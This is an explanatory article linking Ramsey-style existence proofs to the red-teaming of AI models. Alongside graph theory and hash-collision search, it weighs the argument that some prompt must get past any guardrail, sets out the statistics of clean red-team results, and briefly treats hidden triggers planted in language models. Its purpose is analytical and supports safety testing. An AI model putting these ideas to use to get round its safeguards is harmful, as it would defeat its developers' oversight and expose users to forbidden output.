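# Proving that a failing input exists and finding one: Ramsey-style theorems and the red-teaming of AI models

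## Existence proofs, red-teaming and the size of the input space

Some mathematical theorems establish that an object exists without producing it. Many of the best-known ones belong to Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) that grew out of work by the British mathematician Frank Ramsey. Its theorems show that any large enough structure, however messy, contains a regular piece of a given size. Some writers on AI safety reason similarly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They argue that because such a model accepts more possible messages than anyone could ever test, at least one of them must make it misbehave. Whether this reasoning carries over depends on what the theorems assume, which is easiest to see in small cases.

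### Hairs, parties and witnesses

The simplest theorem of this kind is the pigeonhole principle: if there are more objects than boxes, some box must hold at least two objects. For example, a typical head has around 150,000 hairs, and we can safely assume that nobody has more than a million. London has about nine million inhabitants. If we sort them into boxes by number of hairs, there are more people than boxes, so at least two Londoners must have exactly the same number of hairs. This proves that such a pair exists without identifying one, and finding a pair would require counting hairs.

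According to a simple case of Ramsey's theorem, any party of six people must include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers to one another. Six people form 15 pairs, and the two people in each pair either know each other or don't, so there are 2^15, or 32,768, possible parties, the figure given in Scientific American's *Ramsey Theory Extracts Order from Chaos*. A computer could check them all, but a short argument in Deductive Press's textbook chapter *Ramsey Theory* covers every case at once.

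Any guest, say Ann, either knows or does not know each of the other five, so by the pigeonhole principle she knows at least three of them or is a stranger to at least three. Suppose she knows Bob, Carla and Dev. If any two of those three know each other, they and Ann make a trio of acquaintances. If no two of them do, then Bob, Carla and Dev are a trio of strangers. If Ann is instead a stranger to three of the guests, the same argument works with acquaintances and strangers swapped.

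Five people are not enough. If they sit at a round table and each knows only their two neighbours, any three of them will include a pair who know each other and a pair who don't. Six is therefore the smallest number that guarantees three mutual acquaintances or three mutual strangers, which mathematicians write as R(3,3) = 6.

To state the result generally, we can represent people as points in a graph, with a line between any two who know each other. A clique is a set of points with a line between every two of them, and an independent set has no lines between its points. Ramsey's theorem states that for every size k there is a smallest number, R(k,k), such that every graph with at least that many points contains a clique or an independent set of k points. For k = 4, the number is 18.

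A witness is a concrete object that shows an existence claim to be true, such as two named Londoners with 112,406 hairs each. An existence proof is non-constructive if it gives no practical way to produce a witness. A common classroom example proves that an irrational number (one that no fraction equals) can be raised to an irrational power to give a rational result. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational, so this second calculation is an example. One of the two must be a witness, but the proof doesn't show which. The party proof is constructive, since anyone who follows it step by step finds a trio. It is harder to say whether brute force is the only way to find the patterns that Ramsey's theorem guarantees in large graphs.

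### What counts as a failing input

Red-teaming is a search for witnesses, in this case inputs that make an AI system fail. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". People or programs send a model prompts (the text a user submits) and try to provoke behaviour that its developers have prohibited, such as giving instructions for a bomb.

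A failing input is an input on which a system does what its specification forbids, so whether an input fails depends on the specification. Vassilev (2025) observes in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that there is no universal definition of bad output, and works instead with "out-of-policy speech", meaning whatever the organisation that runs the system has decided to block. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the failure rate also depends on the scoring, since a stricter judge who counts borderline answers as harmful raises it without any change to the model.

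Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a harmful answer on one try and a harmless one on the next. Kaur takes an example from a document the AI company Anthropic published about its model Claude 2. The company's testers used 328 prompts and sampled five answers to each. Four prompts drew a harmful answer, and one of those four did so in about half its samples. The share of prompts that failed at least once can be calculated from the published figures, but the share of the 1,640 answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users would encounter, cannot.

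### The argument from size

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, about four characters long on average. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each position in a prompt can hold any of 10^5 tokens. There are therefore (10^5)^1000, or 10^5000, possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two of writing.

A tester who had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang, about 4.35 × 10^17 seconds ago, would have finished about 4 × 10^26 of them, or one for every 2 × 10^4973 possible prompts. For a different search, Scientific American describes a scenario in which each of the universe's roughly 10^82 atoms is a computer making 10^18 checks a second. Over the same period, those computers would have made about 4 × 10^117 checks, a tiny fraction of the 10^5000 needed to cover every prompt. Most possible prompts are gibberish, but even if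 only ten tokens could sensibly follow at each position, 10^1000 prompts would remain, still far too many to test.

The strongest form of the popular argument from such numbers is as follows. A model that has learned from much of the internet can produce things its developers forbid. Its guardrails (safety training, filters and the like) are finite, and the developers tuned them on a tiny sample of prompts. Attackers can endlessly vary the language, the cipher, the cover story and the order of the sentences. The guardrails cannot credibly hold against every one of 10^5000 prompts, so a failing input must exist, just as the trio at the party must. But the argument, like a non-constructive proof, contains no method for finding that input, and red-teamers may search indefinitely without coming across it.

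In June 2026, NIST announced that its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. According to the announcement, there will always be a prompt that works and "it's just a matter of finding it", but the proof gives no method for finding one. Vassilev adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any fixed set of rules for proving things leaves some truths unproved. For any automatic checker, he derives a truth about prompts that the checker cannot verify, namely that no program below a certain length can print a certain prompt. However, a checker may well be unable to verify that and still block the prompt, and the proof does not rule this out. A guardrail that refuses every message is also a counterexample to the general claim, since it is finite and no prompt gets past it. Such a system is useless, which suggests that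 any repaired version of the argument must explicitly assume the system is useful.

The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes a related argument in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He argues that tests can cover only a tiny subset of the situations a model might meet, and that the rule "tell humans the truth" fits the same test results as a rule to tell the truth until some future date and then lie. This is a fair point about evidence. If it is right, tests alone can never rule out a failing input, but it doesn't show that one exists, so it supports less than the popular argument requires.

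Size alone cannot fill the gap. Doubling a whole number never gives an odd result, although there are infinitely many numbers to try. The party theorem works because every pair of guests has only two options, and a guarantee for a language model would need some comparable fact about the model. So several steps in the popular argument need testing:

1. Is there a theorem whose assumptions the model meets, or only a feeling that so large a space must contain a failure?
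2. Is the object that the theorem guarantees a failing input, or some harmless regularity, such as two prompts with the same answer?
3. Does the guarantee cover this model, as its developers trained it, or only models in general?
4. If the proof contains no method of search, does any other method work?
5. Does the size of the space determine how long a search takes?

### How strong a guarantee is

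Birthdays illustrate the differences in strength. In any room with 367 people, at least two share a birthday, because there are only 366 possible dates. This is guaranteed no matter who chose the people or why.

A group of 100 people is not certain to include two who share a birthday. If birthdays fall evenly over the year, the chance that all 100 differ is about 3 in 10 million, so almost every random group of 100 has a matching pair. But a host who knew enough people's birthdays could deliberately invite 100 people with different ones. Exceptions that are very rare among random groups may be common among groups that someone has chosen. This matters for AI because developers put great effort into making a model untypical of models in general.

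Suppose the host of a dinner for ten reads through the guest list and announces that two of the guests share a birthday. Most groups of ten contain no such pair, so no theorem could guarantee one in every group of ten. The host's guarantee applies only to this dinner, and it depends on the host having checked the list.

### Access and density

How hard it is to find a witness depends partly on what the searcher can see. Suppose a program accepts any whole number from 1 to 10 million and crashes only on 7,340,281. A searcher with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs, and will need about five million attempts on average. A searcher with white-box access also has the full description of the system, which in this case is the source code, and can find the number by reading it. A member of the public using a chatbot has black-box access, while a developer has white-box access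 to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Those weights are far harder to read than a line of code.

It also depends on density, the share of inputs that fail under a stated way of sampling them. For the crashing program, the density is one in 10 million if the tester draws evenly from the whole range. The density is zero if the tester draws only numbers below a million, even though the program is the same.

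The number of random tests needed to find a failing prompt depends on the fraction of prompts that fail, not on the size of the input space. If one prompt in a hundred fails, 299 independent random tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, whether the space holds a million prompts or 10^5000. The larger space makes it impossible to test every prompt, but finding one failure does not require testing them all.

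### What a clean test shows

Suppose n independent random tests find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which this probability is at least 5% satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, so p ≈ 3/n. The failure rate is therefore at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

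The rule comes from medicine. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had published series of keyhole operations with no catastrophic injury to a blood vessel. Depending on the series, those results were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000, or even 12 in 100. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the same rule when a trial produces no cases of a feared side effect.

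For 10,000 clean tests the limit is 3 in 10,000, or about one failure in 3,300. A model with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would almost never pass all 10,000 tests. But by Kaur's figures, a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts has a 36.8% chance of passing them all, and one that fails once in 100,000 has a 90.5% chance. Across a hundred million requests, a rate of one in 10,000 means 10,000 failures.

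The tests also have to be independent, and they often aren't, because testers write many prompts as variations on a few templates. Kaur works through a case with families of 25 similar prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family. Such a test provides about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts, so 10,000 prompts would count as roughly 2,900, and the limit would rise to about one in 1,000. On this accounting, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last reply, has run a single trial. Developers' own reports are hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results published by several developers. OpenAI's result concerns repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counts tasks with 30 attempts at each, so neither can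 be used directly in a formula for independent tests.

The limit holds only for the way of sampling that produced the tests. Users may send inputs that the testers almost never drew, and a clean result doesn't limit the failure rate on those inputs. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. That comparison covers ordinary use, but attackers choose prompts they expect to work. Even if a tester could sample evenly from all 10^5000 prompts and saw 10,000 passes in a row, the limit would still allow up to 3 × 10^4996 failing inputs.

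## Finding the clique that Ramsey's theorem guarantees

The standard proof of Ramsey's theorem is a procedure for finding the clique or independent set it guarantees, despite the theorem's reputation for promising a pattern without giving any way to find it. Bourneuf, Folwarczný and colleagues (2022) write the procedure out as an algorithm in *PPP-Completeness and Extremal Combinatorics*. It is fast for a graph that fits in a computer's memory, but a short program can define a graph with too many points for the procedure to finish in practice. Whether a searcher can then do better depends on what they can see and how much computing power they have.

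### The proof as an algorithm

Call two points neighbours if a line connects them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick any point.
2. Sort all the other points into its neighbours and its non-neighbours. Keep the larger group and throw the other away.
3. Label the point "friend" if its neighbours survived, or "stranger" if its non-neighbours did.
4. Repeat with the surviving points until only one is left.

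In a graph with 1,024 points, the first pick leaves 1,023 others, so the larger group has at least 512 points, and we can drop any beyond 512. The second pick leaves 511 others, so the larger group has at least 256. After ten picks, one point remains.

The ten picked points have ten labels, so at least five of the labels must be the same. Suppose five points have the label "friend". Everything that survived the first of those picks was a neighbour of the first point, and the other four points came from among the survivors. The same goes for the second point and the three after it, and so on, so all five are neighbours of one another and form a clique. Five "stranger" labels give an independent set in the same way. (The point left over at the end survived every round, so it can join either kind of set as a sixth member. The usual statement of the theorem ignores it and promises half the base-2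 logarithm of the number of points, which here is five.)

The procedure looks at 1,023 pairs in the first round, 511 in the second and so on down to one, for a total of 2,036. The graph has 523,776 pairs, so the procedure skips more than 99% of them. In general, it looks at fewer than 2N pairs in a graph with N points.

### Erdős's coin flips

A particular graph may contain a much larger clique than this procedure finds. But no procedure can guarantee a much larger one for every graph, because some graphs on 1,024 points have no clique or independent set of 20 points. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős proved this in 1947 without describing any such graph.

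His counting argument uses a random graph, made by flipping a coin for each pair of points and drawing a line if it lands heads. Any 20 points contain 190 pairs. The chance that all 190 coins land heads is 2^-190, as is the chance that they all land tails, so a given set of 20 is a clique or an independent set with probability 2^-189. The number of ways to choose 20 points from 1,024 is less than 1,024^20 / 20!, which is just under 2^139. Multiplying the two shows that the chance that at least one set of 20 is a clique or an independent set is less than 2^-50, or about one in 10^15. Almost every graph on 1,024 points therefore has no such set, so at least one such graph must exist.

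The same count shows that R(k,k) is at least 2^(k/2) for every k, and the halving procedure shows that it is at most 4^k. *Some recent results in Ramsey theory* (2026) credits Erdős's non-constructive proof with starting the probabilistic method, which proves that an object exists by showing that a random one has some chance of qualifying. A refinement of the halving argument that Erdős and George Szekeres published in 1935 guarantees a clique or independent set of seven points in every graph on 1,024 points. The largest size guaranteed for every such graph is therefore between 7 and 19.

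A computer can produce one of Erdős's graphs by simulating 523,776 coin flips. Proving that the graph has no clique or independent set of 20 points is harder, because there are about 5 × 10^41 sets of that size. A program can avoid checking every set by building cliques one point at a time and abandoning a set as soon as two of its points are not neighbours. A coin-flip graph on 1,024 points has on average about 3 × 10^11 cliques of all sizes, and as many independent sets, so a computer could list them all. For a graph on 2^20 points (about a million), the average number of cliques exceeds 10^47. Coin flips would still almost certainly give a graph with no clique or independent set of 40 points, but nobody could confirm this by listing all its cliques and independent sets.

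### Graphs too large to write down

A graph on 2^200 points (about 1.6 × 10^60) is too large to write out, but a small circuit (a network of simple logic gates) can define one. Each point has a 200-bit label, and the circuit takes two labels and outputs 1 if the points are neighbours and 0 if they are not. Ramsey's theorem guarantees a clique or independent set of 100 points in any such graph. To find one, the halving procedure would have to examine about 3 × 10^60 pairs, far more than any computer could check.

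Inspecting the circuit is sometimes enough to find the answer without any search. In an example from *White-Box vs. Black-Box Complexity of Search Problems* (Komargodski, Naor and Yogev, 2017), two points are neighbours if the number of positions where both labels have a 1 is odd. A circuit of about 400 gates can check this for 200-bit labels. Any two labels whose second half repeats the first share an even number of 1s, because each shared 1 in the first half recurs in the second, so no two of them are neighbours. There are 2^100 such labels, and they form an independent set far larger than the theorem guarantees.

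Komargodski and colleagues (revised 2022) asked whether reading the circuit always helps this much. They compared several kinds of access and got sharply different answers.

With black-box access, each query asks whether two points are neighbours. Russell Impagliazzo and Moni Naor observed in 1988 that any method of finding a clique or independent set of n points in a graph on 2^(2n) points needs at least about 2^(n/2) queries in the worst case, even if the method makes random choices. This is because the graph may itself be random, with a coin flip deciding whether each pair of points is joined. A searcher who has asked about M points has seen at most a random graph on M points, and by Erdős's count such a graph rarely has a clique or independent set much larger than 2 log₂ M. For this size to reach n, M must be around 2^(n/2).

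For 2^200 points, n is 100 and the minimum is about 2^50, or 10^15, queries, which would take 13 days at a billion queries a second. The halving procedure needs far more queries than this minimum. Doubling n squares the minimum, to about 10^30.

### A clique that reveals a collision

Komargodski and colleagues proved that the search can still be hard with white-box access to the circuit, if collision-resistant hash functions exist.

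A hash function turns a long string of bits into a shorter one. There are more long strings than short ones, so by the pigeonhole principle some pairs of different inputs must have the same output. Such a pair is called a collision, and a hash function is collision-resistant if no efficient program can find one. Cryptographers know how to build collision-resistant functions if certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, are as hard as they seem. However, attackers have found collisions in some older hash functions.

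The proof uses a construction called the graph-hash product. For a graph on 2^200 points, it works as follows:

1. Take a small graph on 2^50 points that has no clique or independent set of 100 points. By Erdős's count, almost any coin-flip graph of that size will do.
2. Take a collision-resistant hash function that shortens 200-bit labels to 50 bits.
3. Define the large graph by hashing. To decide whether two of its 2^200 points are neighbours, hash both labels and check whether the two results are neighbours in the small graph.
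4. Suppose a program finds 100 points in the large graph that form a clique, as Ramsey's theorem says some clique or independent set must. Hash their labels. If the 100 results were all different, they would form a clique of 100 in the small graph, which has none. At least two of the labels must therefore have the same hash, and that is a collision. The same argument works for an independent set.

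Any program that finds the clique also finds a collision, so if collisions are hard to find, the clique must be too.

The small graph also needs a short description, since 2^50 points have far too many pairs to list a coin flip for each. A fairly short formula can make any 5,000 pairs behave like independent coin flips. That is enough for Erdős's count, which considers only one set of 100 points at a time, and such a set has 4,950 pairs. The paper shows that the search stays hard even for a smaller clique, of only n^δ points in a graph on 2^n points, where δ is any fixed positive number.

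The result concerns circuits deliberately built to be hard. Many ordinary circuits may be as easy to read as the one with the repeated halves. Komargodski and colleagues describe a search problem for which white-box access always helps enormously. Roughly, the task is to find a short program that reproduces a function on more inputs than the program could store as a list. If the function is random and the searcher can only query it, the task is hopeless because random answers cannot be compressed. A searcher who has the function's code can submit that code as the answer. So a proof that a search needs exponentially many queries doesn't, by itself, show that the search is hard for someone who can read the code.

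### Are cliques harder to find than collisions?

The Ramsey problem belongs to a class called TFNP. A search problem is in this class if it is total, meaning that every instance has a solution, and if a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. Ramsey's theorem guarantees a solution, and checking a proposed clique of 100 points takes 4,950 look-ups. But nobody knows a quick way to check the answer when the search is for a large graph without big cliques.

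Pigeon is another problem in TFNP. Its input is a circuit that assigns N + 1 pigeons to N holes, and the task is to find two pigeons in the same hole. The proof of Ramsey's theorem applies the pigeonhole principle repeatedly, so one might expect a program that solves Pigeon to also solve Ramsey, as Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou conjectured.

Jain, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On Pigeonhole Principles and Ramsey in TFNP*, proved that no such conversion works if it has only black-box access to the graph. They considered a harder version of Pigeon, which asks for t pigeons in one hole. By extending the graph-hash product, they showed that a program for finding Ramsey cliques could also solve this version. They then proved that a method for finding two pigeons in one hole cannot, in general, be turned into a method for finding three, even when there are vastly more pigeons than holes.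 Their result does not rule out conversions that read the circuit. Ruling those out would also prove P ≠ NP, the open conjecture that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

### Few queries, unlimited computing

Komargodski and colleagues also studied a searcher with unlimited computing power and black-box access to a function that can be described in at most s bits. They counted only the searcher's queries and proved that a small number is enough to solve every problem in TFNP. If a solution involves k inputs, the simplest version of their method takes at most s × k queries.

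The method is a halving argument. The searcher first lists all descriptions of up to s bits, which gives about 2^s candidates. For every input, the searcher finds the most common answer among the candidates. These answers define a new function, called the consensus. Because the problem is total, the consensus also has a solution, and the searcher can compute one without making any queries.

The searcher queries the real box at the k inputs in that solution. If the answers all match the consensus, the solution is correct for the box too. If an answer differs, the searcher crosses out every candidate that disagrees with the box at that input. At most half of the candidates gave the box's answer, because another answer was at least as common, so the list shrinks by at least half. After at most s rounds, only the right description is left.

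Suppose a million bits are enough to describe the circuit for a graph on 2^200 points. The method then needs at most about a million rounds of 4,950 queries each, or about 5 billion queries, far fewer than 2^50. This doesn't contradict the black-box minimum, which relies on coin-flip graphs that have no short description. But the list begins with about 2^1,000,000 candidates, so no physical computer could carry out the method.

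The argument also fails if the problem isn't total. Consider a program that outputs 1 for a single secret 200-bit input and 0 for everything else. Its description is barely longer than the secret. On any given input, almost every candidate program outputs 0, so the consensus is 0 everywhere and gives the searcher no secret input to test. Each wrong guess eliminates only one of the 2^200 candidates, so the search takes about 2^199 queries on average, however much computing the searcher has. This is a promise problem, because the searcher is told that this program has a secret input, while a very similar program that outputs 0 for everything has none. A hidden trigger planted in a language model raises the same difficulty.

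Some models with a trillion weights have no failing prompt, such as one that refuses every request, so the halving argument's bound on queries doesn't apply to failing prompts in general. The consensus of all the candidate models might have none either, and the argument would then have nothing to test. If finding a failing prompt were a total problem with a single prompt as its solution, about 10^13 queries would be enough, even though there are 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, because a trillion weights of 8 to 16 bits each take about 10^13 bits to describe. At a million queries a second, that would take about four months. The bound also assumes that the same prompt always gets the same answer, which a developer can arrange by fixing the random choices. Even then, the searcher would have to work through about 2^(10^13) candidate models between queries.

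### Writing down a graph without large cliques

The graph-hash product starts from a graph with no large clique or independent set. Deciding each edge by a coin flip produces such a graph with near certainty. Mathematicians have spent decades looking for explicit constructions that avoid randomness. An explicit construction is a rule that defines one particular graph for each size, together with a proof that these graphs have no large clique or independent set.

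The lecture notes *18.218 notes* give an easy one. To avoid cliques and independent sets of 20 points, make 19 groups of 19 points and let two points be neighbours if they are in the same group. A clique must stay inside one group, and an independent set can take only one point from each, so neither can have 20 points. This gives 361 points. A construction by Zsigmond Nagy does better. Its points are all the ways to choose three numbers from 1 to 19, and two points are neighbours if their triples share exactly one number. The gap between these rules and coin flips is small at 20 and enormous at 100:

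| Graph | Points, avoiding sets of 20 | Points, avoiding sets of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 361 | 9,801 |
| Nagy's triples | 969 | 156,849 |
| Coin flips | 1,024 | about 1.1 × 10^15 |

Erdős offered $100 for an explicit construction of graphs whose number of points grows exponentially in k, as it does for coin-flip graphs, where k is the size of the cliques and independent sets the graphs avoid. *A problem on constructive Ramsey bounds* states the challenge, and any growth rate of the form (1 + c)^k with c above zero would meet it. Ihringer and Mattheus (2026) report in *An improved algebraic construction for Ramsey numbers* that nobody had done so by August 2026. Xin Li has come closest, with graphs that have 2^(k^ε) points for some small positive ε. These graphs come from research on extracting reliable randomness from poor sources.

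Constructions that come directly from algebra or geometry are simpler to describe but weaker. The benchmark, by Péter Frankl and Richard Wilson, has roughly s^(¼ log s / log log s) points, which grows faster than any fixed power of s but much more slowly than an exponential. Ihringer and Mattheus raised the ¼ to 1. They planned to use the rank of a matrix (the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent), and ChatGPT 5.6 supplied the first version of the graph and a limit on the size of its cliques. Ihringer and Mattheus then improved the construction and verified the proof. Every independent set in their graph corresponds to a block of the matrix with 1s along the diagonal and 0s on one side of it. The rows of such a block are linearly independent, so no independent set can be larger than the rank, for which there is an exact formula. The proof therefore covers every graph in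 the infinite family without having to list cases.

The gap between explicit constructions and what is known to exist is even wider when the clique and the independent set differ in size. R(s,t) is the smallest number such that every graph with that many points has a clique of s or an independent set of t. For a fixed s, it grows no faster than t^(s−1). In 2026, Domagoj Bradač proved that this is nearly the true rate, and Scientific American's *Mathematicians are closing in on the hidden order inside chaos* reports that an OpenAI model tightened his result within weeks. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists a result on the logarithmic factors in these numbers. Bradač takes a random part of a highly structured graph, which proves that graphs with neither a clique of s nor an independent set of t exist but doesn't identify one. For s = 33, the number of points in his graphs grows at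 close to t^32. In Ihringer and Mattheus's explicit graphs it grows at about t^2.1, and they believe theirs is the first explicit construction for any fixed s to exceed t^2.

### Record graphs found by AI

For small sizes, a single graph is enough to improve a lower bound. Proving that R(6,8) is at least 135, for example, requires a graph on 134 points with no clique of six and no independent set of eight. The graph has 8,911 pairs of points, each either joined or not, so there are 2^8,911 possible graphs, or about 10^2,682. Choosing the edges by coin flip is impractical, because a random graph of this size contains on average about 219,000 cliques of six and 7,800 independent sets of eight.

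*Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (Cremer, 2026), published in October, gives such a graph. It came from guided search, which uses feedback or known structure to choose what to try next. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the model GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote and ran the search programs. Cremer set the goals and proposed several of the strategies.

The search began with a published graph on 133 points that has no forbidden sets. Duplicating one point gave 134 points and 281 forbidden cliques. The program then added and removed individual lines, mostly choosing changes that reduced the number of forbidden sets but sometimes accepting a worse graph to escape a dead end. The count fell to 68, then 38, and after several more rounds to 7.

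The search stalled at a total of seven forbidden sets. In one of these graphs, any change that broke up a forbidden set would have increased the total by at least 17. The agent then tried a different score, which adds up, over all pairs of points, the size of the largest clique or independent set that contains the pair. After 43 changes guided by this score, the graph still had the same seven forbidden sets, but breaking one up would now add as few as eight to the total. The search then got down to six forbidden sets, and six parallel searches that shared their best graphs reduced the count to one. The final phase removed the last forbidden set in 0.46 seconds.

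It is hard to tell which of these ideas mattered most. In short controlled comparisons that started from a graph with seven forbidden sets, neither the usual score nor the new one reduced that number. Two independently written programs searched the finished graph exhaustively for forbidden sets, each in less than a tenth of a second, and found none. R(6,8) is now known to lie between 135 and 423.

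Cremer used similar methods to raise the lower bound on R(8,10) from 343 to 345. The agent found a first improvement less than two hours after he asked for one, and the chatbot GPT-6 Pro found three more graphs of the same size in separate sessions, each from a one-sentence prompt. Earlier in the year, *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) had used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving computer programs, to write search algorithms that improved nine bounds, including those for R(3,13), from 60 to 61, and R(4,19), from 213 to 219.

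AI has also helped find general rules. *Constructions for Nearly Diagonal Book Ramsey Numbers* (Wesley, 2026) studies graphs that avoid "books", sets of triangles that all share one line. A multi-agent system called the Station helped find several infinite families of sizes for which the best possible graph reaches a limit that mathematicians proved nearly fifty years ago.

In *Small Ramsey numbers in Lean*, Kejriwal (2026) used the proof checker Lean to confirm 18 published record graphs, including some from AlphaEvolve. The largest has 173 points. He also reported a series of searches for new records that took little computation, all of which failed. The true values remain open, since a better graph may exist that none of his methods would find.

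### An existence proof that became an algorithm

Erdős's count works when the probabilities of all the possible failures add up to less than one. The Lovász local lemma, which Erdős and László Lovász published in 1975, can work even when the sum is far larger. Suppose each possible failure has a probability of at most p and is independent of all but at most d of the others. If ep(d + 1) ≤ 1, where e is about 2.718, there is some chance that none of the failures happens, however many are possible.

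For example, a million constraints might apply to a long string of bits. Each constraint involves ten of the bits and forbids one of their 1,024 possible settings, so a random string violates it with probability 1/1,024. The lemma guarantees that some string satisfies all the constraints if each one shares bits with at most 375 others. But even if the constraints didn't overlap at all, a random string would satisfy them all with probability of about 10^-424, so repeated sampling would almost certainly never find one that does. The original proof gave no other way to find such a string, and for decades the known algorithms worked only under stricter conditions.

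Robin Moser and Gábor Tardos published a general method in 2010, in *A constructive proof of the general Lovász Local Lemma*. The method starts with a random string. As long as the string violates any constraints, the method picks one of them, flips new coins for its ten bits and leaves the rest alone. Each repair can break up to d = 375 other constraints, but Moser and Tardos proved that the expected number of repairs is at most 1/d per constraint, or about 2,700 for a million constraints.

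An earlier argument by Moser helps explain why. Each repair uses ten new coin flips. A violated constraint forbids exactly one setting of its bits, so anyone who knows which constraints the program repaired, in order, can recover every flip by working backwards from the final string. When the condition holds, a record of the repairs takes slightly less than ten bits per repair. For a very long run, the record and the final string would therefore encode the random flips in fewer bits than there were flips, which can happen only by rare luck.

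After each repair, the method needs a way to find a violated constraint. A computer can check a million short constraints almost instantly. But in a graph on a million points, the constraints would be that no 40 points form a clique or an independent set, and finding a violation by listing cliques could mean listing more than 10^47 of them.

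## Finding collisions in hash functions

Finding the clique that Ramsey's theorem guarantees in a vast graph can be as hard as finding a collision in a hash function. Cryptographers have spent more than thirty years looking for collisions in widely used hash functions. All of these functions have collisions, but finding one takes less than a second for some and, as far as anyone knows, trillions of years for others.

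### Collision resistance

SHA-256, one of the most widely used hash functions, accepts any input shorter than 2^64 bits and returns a 256-bit hash, according to TU Graz's *SHA-256/224*. Software companies publish the hash of a program so users can check that their download is intact. Digital signature schemes usually sign the hash of a document instead of the document itself. If a fraudster has a harmless contract and a ruinous one with the same hash, a signature on the harmless contract is also valid for the ruinous one.

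The pigeonhole principle guarantees that SHA-256 has collisions, even among strings of only 257 bits, and no design can avoid this. Its collision resistance depends entirely on collisions being infeasible to find, to use the term in *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (Alamgir, Nejati and Bright, 2024).

It is awkward to define what it means for collisions in a single fixed function to be hard to find. SHA-256 has collisions, so there is a very short program that prints one, with the collision written into its code, but nobody knows which program it is. Theorists get round this by considering a large family of functions. The attacker has to write the program before a function is picked from the family at random.

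The guarantee also covers functions whose collisions are obvious. *Black-Box PWPP Is Not Turing-Closed* (Hubáček, 2026) states the search problem for any circuit that turns n bits into n − 1 bits. If the circuit only deletes the last bit, anyone who reads it can see that 0000 and 0001 collide.

### The birthday search

The standard way to find a collision without studying the function is to hash many inputs and look for a match. Among q different inputs there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs, or about q²/2. If the function behaves like a random one with n-bit outputs, each pair matches with probability 1/2^n, so the expected number of collisions is about q²/2^(n+1). That number reaches one when q is about 1.4 × 2^(n/2).

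The chance of finding no collision after q inputs is about e^(−q²/2^(n+1)), which falls to one half at q ≈ 1.18 × 2^(n/2). With 365 possible birthdays in place of 2^n possible hashes, the same formula gives the usual answer that 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not.

Finding an input that matches one given hash takes far longer than the birthday search, about 2^n attempts. Each new input has a 1/2^n chance of matching that hash, whereas in the birthday search its hash could match that of any earlier input.

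| Hash length | Function | Birthday search | Matching one given hash | Time for the birthday search at 10^18 hashes a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | MD5 | 2^64 ≈ 1.8 × 10^19 | 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 | 18 seconds |
| 160 bits | SHA-1 | 2^80 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 | 2^160 ≈ 1.5 × 10^48 | 14 days |
| 256 bits | SHA-256 | 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 | 2^256 ≈ 1.2 × 10^77 | 11 trillion years |

None of these figures depends on the number of possible inputs. SHA-256 accepts about 2^(2^64) inputs, a number with more than five billion billion digits, but a birthday search would take just as long if the function accepted only 300-bit strings.

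Storing every hash would be a problem, since 2^64 MD5 hashes would fill about 300 million terabytes. In 1999, Paul van Oorschot and Michael Wiener described a search that avoids this. The searcher builds chains by hashing a random value and then hashing each result in turn, and stores only rare hashes, such as those that end in 20 zeros. If two chains reach the same hash from different inputs, they are identical from then on and reach the same stored hash. The searcher then retraces both chains to find the two inputs that produced their first shared hash, which are the collision.

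The birthday search needs only black-box access, and for a random function no black-box method is much faster, because q queries give at most about q²/2 pairs to compare. A much faster search has to use the function's description. The descriptions of MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 are public, so every attacker has white-box access.

### Tracking a difference through the function

SHA-256 splits its input into 512-bit blocks and mixes each block into a 256-bit state in 64 steps. Each step mixes in one 32-bit word. The first 16 words are the block itself, and a fixed formula computes the other 48 from them.

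The most successful attacks on such functions use differential cryptanalysis. The attacker works with two different messages at once and tracks the difference between the hash function's states as it processes them. This difference must disappear by the end, so the attacker makes a plan, called a differential characteristic, that specifies which bits should differ after each step.

Whether a pair of messages follows the plan depends on details such as carrying in addition. Suppose two 32-bit numbers differ in one bit, and the function adds the same random number to both. Half the time, the sums also differ only in that bit, but otherwise a carry spreads the difference to neighbouring bits. If the numbers differ in their leftmost bit, the carry is discarded, so the difference always stays in that bit. Another operation in SHA-256 uses a bit of one word to select between bits of two other words.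 If the two messages differ only in the bit that isn't selected, the output is the same for both.

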